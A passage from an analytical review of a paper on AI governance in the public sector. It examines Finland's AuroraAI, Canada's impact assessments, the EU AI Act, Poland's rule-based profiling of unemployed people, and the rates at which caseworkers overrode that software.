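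Tupasela, who sat on the programme's ethics board, writes in *Re-enchanted by AuroraAI* that the programme never managed to produce any AI-driven system. This conflicts with the official list of products, but part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI. The programme did produce working software, but its recommendation engine gives everyone the same answer instead of matching people to services as the plans promised.

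AuroraAI therefore did not centralise sensitive data as Kuziemski and Misuraca had described. Their criticism was a fair response to the plans, but events did not confirm it. At a public discussion in November 2023, Ruostetsaari, a senior specialist at the Ministry of Finance, went further and called the ethicists' fears a "dystopian fantasy" based on early ideas. That is too dismissive, because the developers had seriously considered some intrusive features. According to Tupasela, they discussed rewarding people who reached personal goals, but dropped the idea when they realised that the government would be defining a good life. He also reports that privacy rules strictly limited the use of personal data, and that recommendations made without it were too general to be useful. Existing law and objections during development thus did much to restrain the project.

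Public accountability for the money was weaker. When an audience member asked what the network had cost and achieved, the ministry answered that the technology had cost €10 million and that the results were available online.

Some parts continued after the network ended. The state-owned company DigiFinland kept the chatbot and questionnaire software and received early orders from the police and the prison service. A training website continued the work on organising services around people's lives. Ruostetsaari recommended following up the results through the Digital Compass, Finland's digital strategy to 2030. The OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* notes that AI does not feature specifically in that strategy.

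Finland now has general rules on automated decisions. Since May 2023, its Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to decide a case automatically if no part of it needs individual judgement, or if an official has already judged the parts that do. People must write the rules for the decision in advance, so a model cannot decide cases by rules it has derived from data. The authority must tell the person that the decision was automatic, and the person must normally be able to request a free review. These rules would have had little effect on AuroraAI, which recommended services but did not decide who could have them.

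### The frameworks that now exist

Kuziemski and Misuraca wanted a common framework for evaluating the impact of AI in the public sector. When their paper came out, Canada's impact assessment already did part of this. Federal bodies answer the same questions, so outsiders can compare the results. IRCC applies the assessment to automated systems that support officers' decisions, whether or not those systems use AI. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a reply to a parliamentary question, lists assessments for both kinds. This broad coverage suits the three cases because Poland's formula did not use machine learning.

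The Canadian tool is weaker as a measure of impact. A department fills in the questionnaire about its own system, and the outside check may come from elsewhere in the government. For example, data scientists at Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry, reviewed an IRCC system in the *Peer Review of the International Experience Canada Work Permit Eligibility Model*. They checked IRCC's assessment, the quality of the model and the remaining risks. Their technical review was useful but not independent. The questionnaire also covers mainly expected effects and safeguards, and does not require the before-and-after comparison of outcomes that Misuraca and van Noordt proposed.

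The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives public bodies stricter duties. It classes AI as high-risk when authorities use it to assess eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to help examine applications for visas, asylum or residence permits. An authority that uses such a system must assign trained people to oversee it, tell those affected that it is using the system, and assess effects on fundamental rights before first use. It must also register its use in an EU database, although entries on migration are not public. People significantly affected by a resulting decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. Such a right would help with the problem Ansari describes in Canada, where applicants cannot find out how triage affected them.

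Under the Act as adopted, most of these duties apply from 2 August 2026. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make older high-risk systems comply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the 2026 date to December 2027 at the latest.

The Act would still not cover much of what went wrong in Poland. Its definition of AI requires a system to infer how to produce its results, and its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A points system like the Polish one is probably not covered. EU data protection law is broader, because it defines profiling as any automated use of personal data to evaluate a person. But as Kuba and Staszewska explain, its special protection against automated decisions applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. Polish caseworkers had the final say on every profile and changed fewer than 4% of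 them, so the ministry could have argued that a person had made the decision.

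## How later authors have used and corrected the paper

Later researchers have cited *AI governance in the public sector* as a sign of growing political interest in AI, as a study of how governments manage it, and as a source of facts about Canada and Poland. Two researchers in Warsaw have criticised the paper for treating Poland's points system as AI.

### What the paper is cited for

Zuiderwijk, Chen and Salem (2021), in *Implications of the use of artificial intelligence in public governance*, reviewed 26 articles on the subject. They cite Kuziemski and Misuraca twice in passing, first for the "increased policy attention" that AI was receiving, and then for the point that people may trust government less if its use of AI violates their privacy or is unfair. Neither citation depends on the paper's three cases. The review's recommendations are more relevant to the paper. Zuiderwijk and colleagues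 use the same broad definition of AI as Kuziemski and Misuraca, but they ask future researchers to study specific forms of AI instead of AI in general.

Gagua, van der Voort and colleagues (2025) make fuller use of the paper in *Responsible AI Governance in the Public Sector*. They compared 21 empirical studies, including Kuziemski and Misuraca's, of how public bodies put principles such as fairness and transparency into practice. They recorded the setting of each measure, the response it triggered and the result, in order to explain why similar measures succeed in one place and fail in another. They cite the paper when discussing Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which they say made systems more transparent because departments prepared to comply. They add that weak enforcement and a lack of support inside organisations led to biased testing.

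Gagua and colleagues also cite the paper for research on algorithm registers, which are public lists of the systems a government uses, and for a method of averaging incomes that overestimated what casual workers earned. Neither the abstract nor Université Laval's summary mentions these topics. The citation for income averaging may be a numbering error, because the review's table for this type of measure lists a study of Australia and leaves out Kuziemski and Misuraca.

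The review accepted only studies that focused specifically on AI, not on digital technology in general. It included Kuziemski and Misuraca's paper, although one of the paper's three cases, Poland, was a hand-written points system. This could mislead readers of the review's broader conclusions. Gagua and colleagues draw on other studies in the review to argue that AI shifts power towards developers and data scientists, who write value judgements into the software. In Poland, however, ministry officials made the main choices and brought in a statistician late.

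Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi (2024), in *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*, surveyed 703 Jewish Israelis in April 2023 and found that people on the left and in the centre were more willing than people on the right to let AI play a part in government decisions. They cite Kuziemski and Misuraca on Canada and Poland as evidence that governments already use AI this way. They write that Canada "has piloted" a system that evaluates immigration applications, gives recommendations and notes possible red flags, but the visa software had stopped being a pilot in 2022.

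Their account of Poland is out of date. They write that AI is recommending how to allocate resources there, although Poland had ended profiling five years earlier. These errors do not affect the survey's results, which concern attitudes in Israel, but they give readers the impression that Polish job centres were using AI in 2024.

### The criticism that Poland's system was not AI

Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur criticise Kuziemski and Misuraca in a single sentence, writing that they "mistook this simple rule-based system for AI-based technology". They present this as an example of the confusion caused by the ministry's secrecy. They cite a statistical analysis of the Polish formula by Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?"). The 2021 article's bibliography does not include Kuziemski and Misuraca, so it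 supports the critics' account of how the system worked, but not their claim that Kuziemski and Misuraca misunderstood it. The critics are clearly right about how the system worked, since people had set the points and the thresholds.

Secrecy only partly excuses a paper published in 2020, because the scoring had been public since 2016. *Poland*, Tarkowski's 2019 country report for the organisation AlgorithmWatch, had already explained in English how the Panoptykon Foundation obtained it, and described the automated systems in use in the Polish public sector as relatively simple. Misuraca's own companion study also classes the system as rule-based, so "mistook" may be too strong for at least one of the two authors, who may simply have used "AI" loosely.

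The label affects what readers think went wrong. Some machine-learning models are hard to explain even for the people who built them, and publishing such a model may not tell a citizen why it produced a particular score. The Polish formula was opaque because the ministry refused to publish it. Anyone who had the table could see what each answer was worth. The remedy was a freedom-of-information case, which required no new technique for explaining algorithms.

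A table of rules is also easier to correct than a machine-learning system. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur cite legal scholars who warn that developers cannot directly write a new law or court ruling into a machine-learning system, because its rules come from data. In a rule-based system, an official can in principle change the line that conflicts with the law. The Polish ministry had this option but used its control over the formula for other purposes, such as changing the share of people in each profile.

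### What researchers found once they had the formula

Outsiders could test the scoring system because it had been disclosed. In the 2021 analysis, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues used the questionnaire, the points and the ministry's statistical reports to check whether the formula measured what the ministry said it did. They concluded that it failed basic methodological standards.

Most statistical profiling of unemployed people estimates their risk of long-term unemployment, which officials can later check against what happened. The Polish ministry instead borrowed a method from psychological testing, which measures a hidden trait through its visible effects. A mathematics test, for example, measures ability on the assumption that it affects a pupil's answers. The ministry assumed that each person had a hidden "employment potential", made up of their distance from the labour market and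 their readiness to work.

This approach makes little sense for many of the questions. Age, education and place of residence counted towards a person's distance from the labour market. Age and address probably affect a person's chances of finding work, but if the test worked like a mathematics test, that distance would have to cause the person's age or address.

The ministry defended the formula with a statistic called Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to a set of questions correlate. Researchers usually want a value above 0.7, but the ministry accepted 0.6. Its staff repeatedly changed the points to raise alpha. The value for readiness to work rose from 0.395 in the 2013 pilot to more than 0.7, but the value for distance from the labour market was still below 0.6 in December 2014.

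A higher alpha does not make a score better at identifying who needs help. In the final version, a person received 7 points for speaking no foreign language but only 2 for having been unemployed for one to two years. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues found that the points did not have to reflect how strongly each factor affected a person's chances of finding a job.

The answers were unreliable too. In 2019 the researchers surveyed one randomly chosen caseworker in each of 190 job centres. Two-thirds said that unemployed people had trouble answering some of the questions, and 82% said they reworded questions in at least half of their interviews. Sixty-one percent said that at least half of their interviews produced an answer that wasn't on the list. Two people in the same situation could therefore receive different scores if they spoke to different caseworkers.

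The analysis cannot be used to count the people who ended up in the wrong profile, because the ministry never established what the right one would be. It does show that specialists could find the formula's faults by reading documents, without having to reconstruct how a model had learned from data. An unemployed person could have disputed the 7 points for languages on the same basis, if the ministry had published the table and the law had provided a way to appeal.

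### How far the paper can be defended

A defender of the paper could reply that its argument is about power and depends little on the technique, so its use of "artificial intelligence" and "automated decision-making" as synonyms does no harm.

Work by the Polish critics supports this reply. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology* (2018), Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska argued that profiling was political because it affected who received public services, yet the government had introduced it outside democratic oversight. Their argument is close to what Kuziemski and Misuraca say about Poland, and it does not depend on the software being AI.

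The defender could add that the formula was partly based on data. The ministry said it had developed the questionnaire and algorithm through a pilot and tests on 6,605 unemployed people. It also considered reprogramming the software to predict which profiles caseworkers would change, although the reports do not show that it did so. This still falls short of machine learning, because the software did not learn from past cases who was likely to find work.

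The reply defends the paper's claims about power, but not its claim that AI creates problems that rule-based software does not. The Polish case cannot support that claim, because its system was rule-based. It is closer to a counterexample, since a simple table imposed serious burdens on people who had no say in its design.

The contrast makes sense only if "AI" means software that learns from data, and that definition excludes the Polish case. Finland's system was still largely a plan in 2020, so only Canada's could provide evidence of what machine learning added in practice.

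### How often caseworkers overruled the software

Gur and colleagues cite the paper for the claim that Polish clerks question less than 1% of the recommendations they receive. The figure is older than the paper, and later research gives a higher one:

| Source | Figure | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Labour ministry report, cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues | 0.58% of profiles corrected | First half-year of profiling, 2014 |
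| Tarkowski | Less than 1% modified, from official data | Not stated |
| Gur and colleagues | Less than 1% questioned | Present tense, in 2024 |
| Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur | Below 4% corrected | Not stated |

These figures are compatible. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues think that corrections probably became more common after the first months. In November 2014 the ministry tried to encourage them, partly by giving caseworkers a list of standard reasons to choose from. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur take their figure from *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), a study of how caseworkers supervised the algorithm. The early rate is about six corrections per 1,000 profiles, and the later one is fewer than 40. Both are low, but the later figure is the better one for describing the system as a whole.

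The word "question" is also inaccurate, because the ministry counted how often caseworkers changed a profile, and they could doubt one without changing it. In the 2019 survey, 9% of caseworkers said they never corrected a profile that seemed wrong to them, 24% said they usually didn't, and only 18% said they always did. This may be partly because caseworkers had to justify a change but could accept the software's recommendation without explanation.

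The rate also doesn't capture a less visible form of control. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur note that caseworkers sometimes influenced the result through the data they entered. Suppose the score is a simple sum of points and a man is about to receive 61, which would place him in profile III and exclude him from most training. If the caseworker records one of his replies as an answer worth 0 points instead of 8, his total falls to 53 and he enters profile II. The system then records that the caseworker accepted its recommendation, even though the caseworker changed the outcome.

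A low override rate alone cannot show whether the software is usually right, staff defer to it, or staff steer it before it gives a result. The ministry took the small number of corrections as a sign that the formula worked, although its own documents show it knew that caseworkers avoided making them. Gur and colleagues use almost the same figure to suggest that human review means little in practice.

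The rate does show that formal corrections rarely protected people from a bad score. In the first half-year, more than half of the caseworkers made no corrections, and at almost a third of job centres nobody made any. If the software made more than a few mistakes, most of them must have gone uncorrected unless caseworkers had already dealt with them through the questionnaire.

A better test would have staff assess cases without seeing the software's answer. Canada's immigration department did this for the simplest visa applications, and officers agreed with the software 99% of the time. Polish caseworkers accepted 99.4% of profiles in the first half-year, but that figure doesn't measure independent agreement, because they could see the recommendation and had to explain any change.

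Even a blind test would not show whether staff can act on their own judgement in daily work. *How context matters* (2025), a study of human oversight in welfare offices, notes that earlier research focused on the mental limitations that make people rely too much on software. It uses the Polish case to show that policy, office organisation, professional norms and the technology itself also affect how well caseworkers can supervise an algorithm. Telling caseworkers to be more critical would do little if the office gives them no time to write a justification.
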